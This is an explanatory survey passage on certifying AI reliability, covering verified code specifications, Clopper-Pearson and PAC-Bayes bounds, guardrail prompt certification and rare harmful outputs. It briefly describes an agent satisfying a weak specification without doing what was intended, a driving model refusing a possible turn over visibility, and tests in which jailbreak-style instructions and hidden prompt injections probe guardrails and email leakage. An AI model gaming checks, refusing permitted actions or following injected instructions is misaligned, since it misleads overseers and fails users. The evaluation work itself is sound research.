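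Claude Opus 4.8 produced fixes that passed hidden tests for 85.0% of the issues. Ma and colleagues then had an AI auditor search for inputs on which each fix behaved differently from a known correct one, which lowered the rate to 58.2%. Nearly a third of the fixes that had passed every test therefore failed the audit, though some differences may concern behaviour that the issue left open. With a correct specification, the model resolved 95.1% of the issues. Telling it only which functions to change raised the rate to 88.2%, so that information accounts for part of the gain.

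When the model had to write its own specification, it did no better than without one. In a separate test, only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit, and most of the others failed because they covered only part of the required behaviour. Proof search has improved so quickly that writing the specification is now harder than finding the proof.

### Specifications that prove too little

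A verifier will accept a program that gives it almost nothing to prove. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier method for generating verified programs. The Dafny verifier accepted 99.1% of the generated programs on a standard set of coding tasks. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so Dafny had checked such things as whether they finish, and not whether their results are right. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a separate specification, though a postcondition can be meaningful without such a reference.

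Requiring a reference to the specification helps only if the specification is strong enough. Vempaty and colleagues enforced this requirement in their system, and 11% to 15% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests. Xie and colleagues tested their expert-reviewed postconditions on deliberately wrong answers and found 60 that were incomplete. One postcondition, for a problem about finding the first and last positions of a number in a list, accepted the positions −9 and −8.

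### No errors among accepted outputs, but perhaps few outputs

Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, compares a logical check on each output with a statistical guarantee about a population of outputs. If a verifier is sound for a formal specification S, then on any population where it accepts something,

P(output violates S | verifier accepts it) = 0

The formula does not determine how many outputs the verifier accepts. Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs and 100 of them meet the specification. A sound verifier might accept 60, rejecting the 900 wrong programs and 40 correct ones whose proofs are missing or incomplete. All the accepted programs meet the specification, but the user gets only 6% of what the model wrote. A worse model would reduce that share, but every accepted program would still be correct.

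Correct work can lack a formal proof simply because the proof is hard to write. *Complexity and Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, describes a step in a classic theorem that is obvious to any expert but very complicated to formalise in Lean. The step is to show that a certain simple calculation runs quickly.

A statistical guarantee might instead give 95% confidence that at most 1% of accepted outputs are wrong and that the system accepts at least half of all outputs. Correctness can be judged by a standard that only human experts can apply, as long as they label a sample. But the guarantee holds only for one version of the model and one population, and it can't establish with certainty whether any individual output is correct.

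Repeated attempts also affect the two guarantees differently. If a filter wrongly accepts 1% of bad outputs, and a model submits 100 independent bad outputs, the chance that at least one gets through is 63%. A sound verifier accepts no output that violates the specification, so an agent can safely keep trying until it succeeds. If the specification is weak, however, more attempts make the agent more likely to find a program that meets the specification without doing what was intended.

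A proof of a narrow property is not necessarily better than statistical evidence about a broad one. In Tan's example, an AI model wrote a program that defines the shape of an aircraft wing part. The program passed all 23 automatic checks on the geometry, but those checks did not establish that the part was strong enough. The calculated stresses looked favourable but were not sufficient evidence, so the decision went to an engineer.

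### Outputs with no formal specification

Even in programming, some requirements are hard to formalise. Ma and colleagues also tried their method on 266 larger tasks, and it failed on 22 of them because the required change did not affect anything their specifications could describe. Most of these changes only renamed or moved code, which can matter a great deal to the people who maintain it.

It is harder to prove an output correct when it is advice, a summary or an action by an AI agent. A program can check that every figure in a summary of a medical report appears in the report, but it cannot check in the same way whether the summary leaves out something the patient needed to know, and two doctors may disagree about that. A company can prevent an agent from emailing anyone outside the company by checking each address, but that check does not show whether a message misleads the colleague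 who receives it. People can judge a sample of such outputs to estimate how often the system fails, but this does not prove that the next output is acceptable.

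## What can be claimed from a test on a finite sample?

Suppose a tester draws n cases independently from one source, runs the system on each and finds k failures. The tester wants to estimate p, the system's failure rate over all cases from that source. The natural estimate is k/n, but a lucky sample can make it too low, so the tester also wants an upper limit on p that allows for luck.

The tester has to define a failure before counting failures. In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) evaluate control programs whose suppliers keep the code secret. They count a run as a failure if the program breaks a safety limit or does not complete its task, because a program can avoid every safety violation by ending each test run immediately.

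### From a count of failures to a bound

If the cases are i.i.d., the number of failures K follows the binomial distribution:

P(K ≤ k) = Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 0, …, k

The Clopper-Pearson bound is the value of p at which this probability equals δ, the risk of error that the tester accepts, such as 5%. At any higher failure rate, a result this good would be even less likely. With no failures, the sum has only one term. For 1,000 cases and δ = 0.05,

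(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.30%

Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler bound. For any margin t, the probability that k/n falls short of p by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives, with confidence 1 − δ,

p ≤ k/n + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

For 1,000 cases and 95% confidence, the margin is 3.9 percentage points, however many failures there are.

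| Failures in 1,000 cases | Observed rate | Hoeffding | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3.9% | 0.30% |
| 10 | 1% | 4.9% | 1.7% |
| 100 | 10% | 13.9% | 11.7% |

The difference between the Hoeffding and Clopper-Pearson bounds is largest when failures are rare, because Hoeffding's margin has to be wide enough for p near 50%, where the number of failures varies most from sample to sample. *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) proves that Clopper-Pearson is never looser than Hoeffding. Hoeffding's inequality is still useful because it also covers scores that lie anywhere between two limits. GS and colleagues use it for a program's average reward and Clopper-Pearson for its failures.

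A test with no failures in 1,000 cases cannot rule out a failure rate of 0.30%. At that rate, a service that answers ten million queries a day would fail 30,000 times a day. The true number may be far lower, or even zero. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about three million cases without a failure.

The two parts of "probably approximately correct" correspond to two numbers, ε and δ. *Synthesizing Machine Learning Programs with PAC Guarantees via Statistical Sketching* (Bastani, 2021) uses the example of a program that detects people in images. The program is *approximately* correct if it is wrong on at most a fraction ε of images from the source. This is only *probably* true because there is a chance, at most δ, that the sample is unrepresentative and the program's error rate is above ε. In the test without failures, ε is 0.30% and δ is 5%. Increasing the confidence from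 95% to 99.9% with the same sample raises the bound only from 0.30% to 0.69%. Halving ε at the same confidence takes twice as many cases.

A detector with a low error rate over all images can still miss many of the people in them, so Bastani also defines a conditional guarantee for the images that contain a person. This guarantee needs more data. If only 2% of images contain a person, a random sample of 1,000 would include about 20 of them. Even if the detector found the person in all 20, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on its miss rate would be 14%.

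### Small benchmarks and related questions

A common shortcut treats k/n as if it followed a normal distribution, which for 95% confidence gives the limit

k/n + 1.645 · √((k/n)(1 − k/n) / n)

With one failure in 100 cases, this limit is 2.6%, while Clopper-Pearson gives 4.7%. With no failures, it is zero, however small the test. A system that fails on 2% of cases has a 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%, chance of showing no failures on a 50-question benchmark. The limit is therefore wrong 36% of the time, when it should be wrong at most 5% of the time. GS and colleagues reject such intervals for reliability guarantees because they are least accurate when the failure rate is close to 0 or 1.

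All of these formulas assume independent cases. GS and colleagues can meet this assumption by resetting their simulator to a fresh random state before each run. Benchmark questions, however, often share a source, which can make their results dependent. Suppose a benchmark has ten questions about each of 100 documents, and the system answers all 1,000 correctly. If a confusing document would make it fail on all ten questions, the test gave only 100 independent chances to see a failure.

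A cautious tester can treat each document as one case and count it as a failure if any of its ten answers is wrong. With no failures in 100 documents, the bound is 3.0%, ten times the figure for 1,000 independent questions. This bound also applies to the failure rate per question, and it holds however closely the ten questions are related, as long as the documents are independent draws. If the tester can estimate the correlation ρ between answers about the same document, a less cautious approximation is to divide the number of questions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions per document. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.3, the 1,000 questions count as about 270 independent ones.

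Sampling several answers to each prompt raises the same problem. Suppose a model fails on 5% of all answers and is tested with ten answers to each of 100 prompts. If it fails 5% of the time on every prompt, the test is as informative as one with 1,000 separate prompts. But if it always fails on 5% of prompts and never on the rest, the nine extra answers per prompt add no information. The tester doesn't know in advance which case is closer to the truth, so the safe choice is again to count prompts rather than answers.

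### Choosing the best of many prompts

Developers usually test several versions of a system and keep the best. Suppose they test 20 versions and calculate a 95% bound on the error rate of each. If the bounds fail independently, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The version with the lowest bound is also especially likely to have been tested on a sample that made it look better than it is.

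The union bound corrects for this. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events are independent. If each of N bounds has a probability of δ/N of being wrong, the probability that any of them is wrong is at most δ. The bound for the version the developers choose therefore holds with probability at least 1 − δ, however they choose it.

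Jawad and colleagues apply this correction to guardrails, language models that read a message and either block or allow it. Their developer sets a limit on the share of attacks that the guardrail misses and wants it to allow as many harmless messages as possible. Only the guardrail's instructions, its system prompt, can change. The simpler of their two methods has four steps:

1. Generate 20 prompts using training data.
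2. Run the guardrail with each prompt on a separate certification set, and calculate a Clopper-Pearson bound on its missed-attack rate with δ = 0.10/20 = 0.005.
3. Keep the prompts whose bound is within the limit.
4. Choose the one that allows the most harmless messages.

With at least 90% confidence, every prompt that survives step 3 meets the limit. The table gives the largest number of missed attacks allowed under a 10% limit, calculated from their formula and the sizes of two of their certification sets.

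| Dataset | Attacks | If there were only one prompt | With 20 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA (instructions hidden in documents) | 903 | 78 (8.6%) | 67 (7.4%) |
| Deepset (attacks in user messages) | 149 | 9 (6.0%) | 5 (3.4%) |

The correction matters more for the small dataset. With GPT-4o mini as the guardrail, the method found an acceptable prompt for the 10% limit on BIPIA but none on Deepset. In a final test, the BIPIA prompt missed 6% of attacks and allowed 84% of harmless messages, while the original prompt missed 60% and allowed 90%. The method returned no prompt for four of the 12 combinations of model, dataset and limit.

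The union bound requires the developers to fix the 20 prompts before seeing the certification results. Jawad and colleagues' other method, CRISP, keeps rewriting prompts in response to those results, so it needs a stricter procedure that limits how much each result reveals. CRISP found an acceptable prompt in all 12 combinations. They also ran it on 50 random splits of BIPIA with a 20% limit. It returned a prompt for 49 of them, and all 49 prompts stayed within the limit on the test data. The splits overlap, so these results are not independent, but the average missed-attack rate of 9% suggests that the bound is cautious.

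The certificate covers one attempt per attack. Jawad and colleagues also tried up to 100 variants of each of 30 attacks, counting an attack as successful if the guardrail allowed any variant. With a prompt from an ordinary optimiser, MIPROv2, the guardrail had missed 37% of single attacks, but about 80% of the 30 attacks succeeded within 40 attempts. With the CRISP prompt for the 10% limit, at most two of the 30 (7%) succeeded within 100 attempts. The 95% Clopper-Pearson upper bound for two successes in 30 is about 20%. With the CRISP prompt, the guardrail also blocked 42% of harmless messages in the main test, which may explain part of its low miss rate.

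### Bounds calculated from the training data

The union bound gets looser only slowly as the number of candidates grows. For a version with no failures in 1,000 cases, the 95% bound is 0.30% if it was the only candidate, 0.60% if there were 20, and 1.7% if there were a million. Training itself can therefore be treated as a choice among candidates with different weights.

A generalisation bound limits how much worse a network can be on new cases than on its training examples. Because those examples shaped the network, the bound has to allow for every network that training could have produced. A held-out test needs no such correction, because its cases played no part in training and only one network has to be considered, whatever its size.

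Compression bounds do this by giving each network a different share of δ. Before seeing the data, the developers fix a code that describes every possible network as a string of bits, in which no description is the beginning of another. A network with a description of L bits gets a share of δ/2^L. These shares add up to at most δ, so the union bound applies, and Hoeffding's inequality becomes

failure rate ≤ failure rate on training examples + √((L · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

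PAC-Bayes bounds generalise this idea by replacing the shares with a prior, which is a probability distribution over networks. The developers choose the prior before seeing the data. The bounds can also cover a random mixture of networks. As *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) explains, the penalty depends on the chosen network's probability under the prior, and the developers may use any procedure to choose the network.

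A bound is vacuous if its upper limit on the failure rate is 100% or more. With 1,000 examples, the formula gives a vacuous bound for any description longer than about 2,900 bits, which is room for fewer than 200 16-bit weights. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) attributes the vacuousness of classical bounds for language models mainly to the models' immense number of parameters.

Developers can avoid describing a whole language model if they start from an existing one and describe only the change. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, did this for five models that classify chatbot responses as safe or unsafe. They compared LoRA, a standard method that trains small additional matrices, with their own LoRA-GT, which trains between one and four numbers per layer and rounds them heavily. For a model with 32 layers,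 the smallest version of LoRA-GT takes 80 bits. By the formula above, 80 bits add about 19 percentage points to the error rate on 792 training examples. Lamb and colleagues use a tighter formula. These are their results for a model with 8 billion parameters, at 95% confidence:

| Dataset | Training examples | LoRA test error | LoRA bound | LoRA-GT test error | LoRA-GT bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
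| Egida | 792 | 9.7% | 100% | 15.8% | 36.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 10.7% | 100% | 14.3% | 26.5% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 11.2% | 100% | 15.1% | 17.8% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 14.1% | 100% | 16.2% | 16.9% |

On BeaverTails, the LoRA-GT bound is less than one point above the test error, which is very tight for a bound computed from training data. But the model with the vacuous bound is more accurate on all four datasets, and a held-out test could certify it. If such a model made 16 errors on 158 held-out cases (a fifth of the number of Egida's training examples), the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on its error rate would be 15%.

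Lamb and colleagues argue that their method is most useful when labelled data are scarce, because it leaves all the examples available for training. In their own comparison, its advantage was narrow. On the two small datasets, a held-out bound was tighter than theirs once they set aside about 10% of the examples, and on Aegis 1% was enough. Their bound also assumes that the original model does not depend on the certification examples, which is hard to check when the examples come from a public benchmark.

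The tightest bounds for language models trained from scratch come from *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026), which gives a much shorter way to describe a network with up to billions of parameters. A "student" model generates candidate texts for its own training, and a "teacher" trained on real data selects which ones it learns from. Anyone who knows the student's starting point and the list of selections can repeat the training exactly, so the list fully describes the student. For models trained on about 20 tokens (pieces of text) per parameter, the description takes roughly one bit per parameter, and less per parameter as models grow, so the bounds are tighter for larger models.

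These bounds concern the average loss when predicting the next token. At one bit per parameter, with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, Qiu and colleagues' formula adds at least 0.6 to the training loss, so the typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token could be about half as high on new text as on the training text. This tells us something about how language models learn, but it does not limit how often a chatbot's answers are false or harmful. The bound also applies only to the student, not to the teacher or to a model trained in the ordinary way. A held-out test is simpler and usually gives a tighter bound for a particular deployed model.

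### Certifying a distribution of prompts

A held-out test needs a source of cases, and *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language, also called Lumos, for specifying one. The programmer defines a graph whose nodes might be diseases, drugs or objects on a road, and sets the probability of selecting each node. The program picks nodes at random, turns them into a prompt and sends it to the model. A separate "judge" program then checks whether the response is acceptable. After repeating this process independently, the program calculates a confidence interval for the probability of an acceptable response, for example with the Clopper-Pearson method.

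In one application, Chaudhary and colleagues used images from a driving simulator to test two models that answer questions about pictures, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B. They used 200 images for each combination of model, task and weather. The table gives their 95% intervals for the probability of a correct answer.

| Question | Model | Clear weather | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a right turn possible? | LLaVA | 89–96% | 50–62% |
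| Is a right turn possible? | Qwen2-VL | 78–88% | 3–10% |
| Is it necessary to stop? | LLaVA | 19–30% | 58–71% |
| Is it necessary to stop? | Qwen2-VL | 49–61% | 79–90% |
| Does a building block the route? | LLaVA | 58–73% | 48–63% |
| Does a building block the route? | Qwen2-VL | 76–88% | 81–91% |

Each of the 12 intervals has its own 5% risk of being wrong, so the union bound guarantees only 40% confidence that all 12 are right. This hardly matters for Qwen2-VL's right turns, where the two intervals are far apart. It is less certain that the result in rain is a critical safety failure, as Chaudhary and colleagues describe it, because the correct answer in this test is always "yes" and every error is therefore a refusal to make a possible turn. In one example, the model's answer was that the turn was inadvisable because of poor visibility. LLaVA's failure to stop for a visible barrier is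 more clearly dangerous.

The result for stopping depends on how often the programmer puts a barrier in the road. A model that always answered "no" would be right 50% of the time if half the scenes had a barrier, and 99% if one in a hundred did. Each figure would be correct for its distribution, but neither would measure how well the model recognises barriers.

Chaudhary and colleagues also tested whether models reveal private email addresses. They took ten prompts based on emails from Enron and made 50 versions of each by adding random mixtures of instructions designed to defeat the model's safeguards. For each version, a verifier called Beaver calculated limits on the probability of a leak across all the responses the model could give. This removes the uncertainty from sampling responses, but not from testing only 50 versions of each prompt.

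Qwen3-4B is reported, with 95% confidence, to have at least a 24% chance of leaking an address. That figure averages ten separate lower bounds, each with up to a 2.5% risk of being wrong, so the union bound guarantees only 75% confidence, though the true confidence is probably higher. When one response per prompt was sampled with the model's default settings, the interval for the chance of avoiding a leak was 94–99%. These settings can make unlikely responses rarer or exclude them, so the two results describe different ways of running the same model.

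The judge can also make mistakes, and the interval then applies to the rate of failures it reports rather than the true failure rate. If a judge reports no failures in 1,000 cases but misses real failures in up to 2% of all cases, the upper bound on the true failure rate rises from 0.30% to 2.3%.

Unless the programmer bases the probabilities on real use, the distribution reflects only the programmer's choices. One Lumos program creates medical questions from a graph of diseases and drugs, such as which drug treats one disease but is dangerous for people with another. If it selects every drug with equal probability, a rarely prescribed drug counts as much as a common one. That is reasonable for comparing two models or finding weaknesses, but the failure rate is not the rate patients would experience. A hospital could set the probabilities from its own records, but the questions would still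 follow the program's templates rather than patients' own wording.

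## How can very rare failures be bounded?

After n test cases with no failures, the 95% Clopper-Pearson bound is the failure rate p at which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the test has one failure, the 3 becomes 4.7, and with three failures it becomes 7.8.

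### One failure in a billion hours

The rule also works for running time if the failure rate per hour is constant. A target often quoted for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Showing by testing that a system meets this target takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years. The target is not excessive. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a system that only just meets it has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft may have many such systems.

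Running many copies at once shortens the test, but usually not by enough. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considered a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than one in a billion per hour. With 10,000 copies running, the first failure would take 114 years on average. A developer with a fast simulator could run a million copies and finish three billion hours of testing in about four months, but the bound would cover only the situations the simulator produces.

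Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined two ways to reduce the amount of testing needed. One is to extrapolate from debugging. Developers fix each bug that a failure reveals, and a "reliability growth model" fits a curve to the falling failure rate. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. If the fitted curve continued, the program would meet the flight target after 23 fixes. But finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years, because by then the program would hardly ever fail.

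Littlewood and Strigini note that a fix can also introduce a new fault, and that only a long failure-free run afterwards can show that it did not. The same is true of retraining a neural network after a failure, because retraining can change how the network behaves on inputs it used to handle correctly.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, at least two versions fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. If they all fail on the same inputs, the rate stays at one in a million. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails,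 the others are more likely to fail too.

Testing whether versions of a program fail independently takes about as long as testing the whole system. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A 100-year test would probably show no joint failure. Anyone who then assumed independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

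A more practical response is to design the rest of the system so that it does not need such reliable software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British guidelines for nuclear plants that barred safety assessments from assuming that software fails on fewer than one in 10,000 demands. By the rule of three, 30,000 failure-free demands are enough to demonstrate that rate. Separate safety mechanisms have to provide the rest of the protection.

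### What prior evidence can add

A confidence bound uses only the test results. A Bayesian argument also uses a prior, which describes what an assessor believed before the test, to calculate a probability that the system will keep working. This probability describes the assessor's knowledge. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* calls it epistemic and calls the system's true failure probability, which is usually unknown, "aleatory".

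Suppose the assessor initially treats all failure rates as equally plausible. Littlewood and Strigini show that after t₀ failure-free hours, the probability of lasting another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours, the system has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 but only a 0.1% chance of lasting another million.

A more optimistic prior gives a higher figure, but mostly because the assessor was optimistic to begin with. The test changes the probability as follows:

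P(lasts a million more hours | passes) = P(passes and lasts a million more hours) / P(passes)

In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an assessor initially gives a program a 46% chance of running for a million hours without failing. The same prior implies a 92% chance that the program will pass a 1,000-hour test, so passing raises the 46% only to 50%. They conclude that anyone who believes in a million-hour system after such a short test must already have believed in it before the test.

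Suppose an assessor gives a program a 25% chance of running for a million hours without failure and a 50% chance of passing a 1,000-hour test. If the program passes, its chance of lasting a million hours rises to 50%. But the assessor must already have believed that half of all programs that survive 1,000 hours will last a million, and the test provides no evidence for this.

It is hard to justify a full prior, which assigns a probability to every range of failure rates. In a conservative Bayesian argument, the assessor defends only one or two beliefs and assumes the worst about everything else. For example, the assessor might be 90% sure that a program has no faults because someone has proved it correct. If the program does have faults, the worst failure rate to assume after n successful cases is about 1/n. A much higher rate would probably have shown up in the test, and a much lower one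 would rarely matter. If θ is the prior probability of no faults, the probability that the next case fails is at most

(1 − θ) / (e · θ · n), where e ≈ 2.718

With θ = 0.9 and 1,000 successful cases, this is about one in 24,000, compared with about one in 1,000 for the assessor who treats all rates as equally plausible. To reach one in a billion, the first assessor needs about 41 million successful cases and the second about a billion. The first assessor can also be at least 90% sure that the program will never fail, a confidence that no finite test could justify without a prior.

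These gains depend on having good grounds for the 90%. A development method's record could provide them. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, with no other information, the next project succeeds with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n successes in n projects. This probability is 92% after ten successes and reaches 99% after 98. But a project counts as a success only if its product is ultra-reliable, and showing that for each earlier product would require the same evidence that is so hard to get.

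A proof can give better grounds for believing that a system has no faults, but the assessor has to allow for mistakes in the proof and for differences between the real system and the one it describes. For most learned systems, however, it is unreasonable to believe that there are no faults at all. An image classifier is expected to mislabel some photographs, so θ is 0 and the formula gives no useful limit. The argument is more promising for a narrow property, or for a region of inputs that a verifier has covered, if the assessor can measure from unlabelled logs how often inputs fall inside it.

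### How many miles without a death?

Cars have a much less demanding target than airliners, because human drivers cause fatal crashes fairly often. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, concluded that testers would need hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate the reliability of autonomous vehicles. Their best-known figure is 275 million miles without a death. As *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* explains, it is the distance needed to show with 95% confidence that the death rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles. The rule of three gives the same result:

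3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take more than 12 years to cover this distance. If a single death occurred, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

One company has now almost reached the original figure with paying passengers. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026. It compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas:

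| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The first row corresponds to about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. The 95% upper bound on Waymo's rate, 7.8/n, is 2.9 such crashes per 100 million miles, which is 86% below the human rate. This is strong evidence that Waymo has fewer serious crashes than the average driver on these roads, even though the bound is based on only a few crashes.

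Waymo doesn't yet have comparable evidence about deaths. At a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, one would expect about three deaths over the distance it has driven, so even a record of no deaths would only just be convincing. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately and acknowledges that it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant comparison.

Anyone who counts deaths must also decide which ones are failures of the system. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) describes a crash in Dallas in which another car hit the man first. Waymo's comparisons include crashes regardless of fault, which avoids arguments about blame but means that the rates measure involvement in crashes rather than driving errors.

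The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, independently checked part of Waymo's record. Its article *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles. Per mile, they had 68% fewer of these crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same places. The researchers had to judge from written descriptions which crashes a person would have reported. They could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because other companies do not publish their driverless mileage. The abstract of the study, *Rise of the machines*, limits the results to the vehicles studied.

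Waymo's figures also combine many software releases. Suppose the latest release had driven 10 million miles without a serious crash. That record alone would rule out only rates above 30 per 100 million miles, which is higher than the human rate of 21. Combining releases makes sense for measuring the service's effect so far, but applying the result to a new release means assuming that it is at least as safe as the earlier ones.

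### Estimating rare failures of a language model

Testing a language model costs far less than testing a car, but some of the model's failures are still too rare to observe by ordinary sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

Importance sampling makes rare cases common in the test and then corrects for this. The tester draws each input x from a distribution Q instead of the distribution D that the model meets in use, and gives each failure the weight D(x)/Q(x). Suppose one request in a million is in an unusual dialect, and the model fails on 20% of those. The tester draws 1,000 requests, half of them in the dialect, and sees about 100 failures. Each has a weight of 0.000001/0.5, so the estimated failure rate is

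100 × 0.000002 / 1,000 = 0.0000002

or one in five million. This is correct if the model fails only on the dialect. But suppose it also fails on every request that contains a certain code, and one request in 100,000 contains it. The true failure rate is then about 50 times the estimate. If the other half of the test requests come from ordinary use, the chance that any of them contains the code is only 0.5%, so the tester will almost certainly miss the problem.

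The tester could still calculate a valid upper bound for failures outside the dialect. Since only half the test requests come from ordinary use, seeing no such failures in n draws gives a bound of 6/n, which is worse than the 3/n from ordinary sampling. Importance sampling gives precise estimates for kinds of failure the tester already knows how to find, but it doesn't make other kinds easier to rule out.

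Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, accept that importance sampling will probably fail when it is hard to find any input that produces the output, so they also tried a method that needs no such input. The method records the model's activations, the numbers calculated inside the model, just before the model chooses a token. It splits each set of activations into two parts, assumes the parts are independent, and combines the first part from one input with the second part from another. With 10,000 inputs, this gives 100 million combinations, some of which may produce the rare output.

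The method ensures only that the parts are uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition than independence. Suppose the first part is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the second is its square. The two are uncorrelated, but the first is never 1 when the second is 0, a combination that would have probability 1/9 if they were independent. The estimate can therefore be badly wrong for the same reason as the calculation for three program versions, and the failures are again too rare to check the assumption of independence directly.

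In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) score each test query by the probability that it leads the model to produce the unwanted behaviour. They then use the highest scores to predict the highest scores in a much larger set of queries. As a simplified example, suppose that among 10,000 queries, 100 score at least one in a million, ten score at least one in 100,000, and one scores at least one in 10,000. Queries become ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in score. If this pattern continues, the highest score among ten million queries will be about one in ten.

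The forecast is useful because it points to a danger that did not appear in the test queries, but the pattern may not continue. If the model always fails on one query in a million, a test with 10,000 queries has a 99% chance of containing none of them. Jones and colleagues hope that past queries will often be representative of future ones. They suggest that future forecasts include uncertainty estimates and a test of how well the fitted curve matches the tail. A margin of error calculated from the fitted curve would cover chance variation around it, but not the possibility that the curve is wrong.

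These methods therefore produce estimates rather than bounds. So does more recent work that applies importance sampling to a model's replies, such as *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026).

### A certain lower bound on harm

For a single prompt, we can prove a lower bound on the probability of a harmful reply. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a reply gives the probability of the whole reply. If a model begins a reply with "Sure" with probability 0.01 and then continues in one particular harmful way with probability 0.2, that reply has probability 0.002. The total probability of a harmful reply is therefore at least 0.002, whatever the other replies are.

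Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search for many harmful replies and add up their probabilities. They use a classifier to define harm and treat any reply with a harmful beginning as harmful, so they can count every continuation of that beginning at once. The search may miss harmful replies, but it never counts one twice, so the sum cannot exceed the true probability of a harmful reply except through rounding. The bound has no confidence level because it does not depend on a random sample.

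They compared this bound with ordinary sampling on four prompts, allowing each method about 1,000 generated tokens. The ranges cover different settings for how randomly the model chooses its tokens:

| Prompt asks for | Model | Upper bound from sampling (95%) | Certain lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingredients of an explosive, for authorised use | Phi-4 | 25–28% | 0 to 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Ingredients of an explosive, for a bomb | Llama 3.2 3B | 4–5% | 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ to 6 × 10⁻⁷ |
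| Software for breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi | Llama 3.2 3B | 9% | 4 × 10⁻²⁸ to 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Ways to rob a bank | Llama 3.2 3B | 9–12% | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 1 × 10⁻⁶ |

Sampling found no harmful replies, so its lower bound was always zero. Its upper bounds are high because 1,000 tokens allow only about a dozen to a hundred replies. The largest lower bound, for the question about robbing a bank, is 1.3 in a million. If people asked that question ten million times with those settings, the model would give at least 13 harmful replies on average, but a user who asked once would almost certainly see a harmless reply. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) also distinguishes a model's reply on one occasion from the total probability of all its harmful replies.

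A lower bound can prove that a model is unsafe only if there is a stated limit to compare it with. If a developer allows a harmful reply to this question at most once in ten million times, a lower bound of 1.3 in a million proves that the model breaks the limit. Finding a harmful reply that has a tiny probability proves much less, because language models normally give every token a probability above zero unless their settings exclude the unlikely ones. Nazeri and colleagues treat the harmful replies they found as proof that the model "cannot be certified for safety", but one of their bounds for Phi-4 is below 10⁻³³, and a reply that unlikely would never occur in practice.

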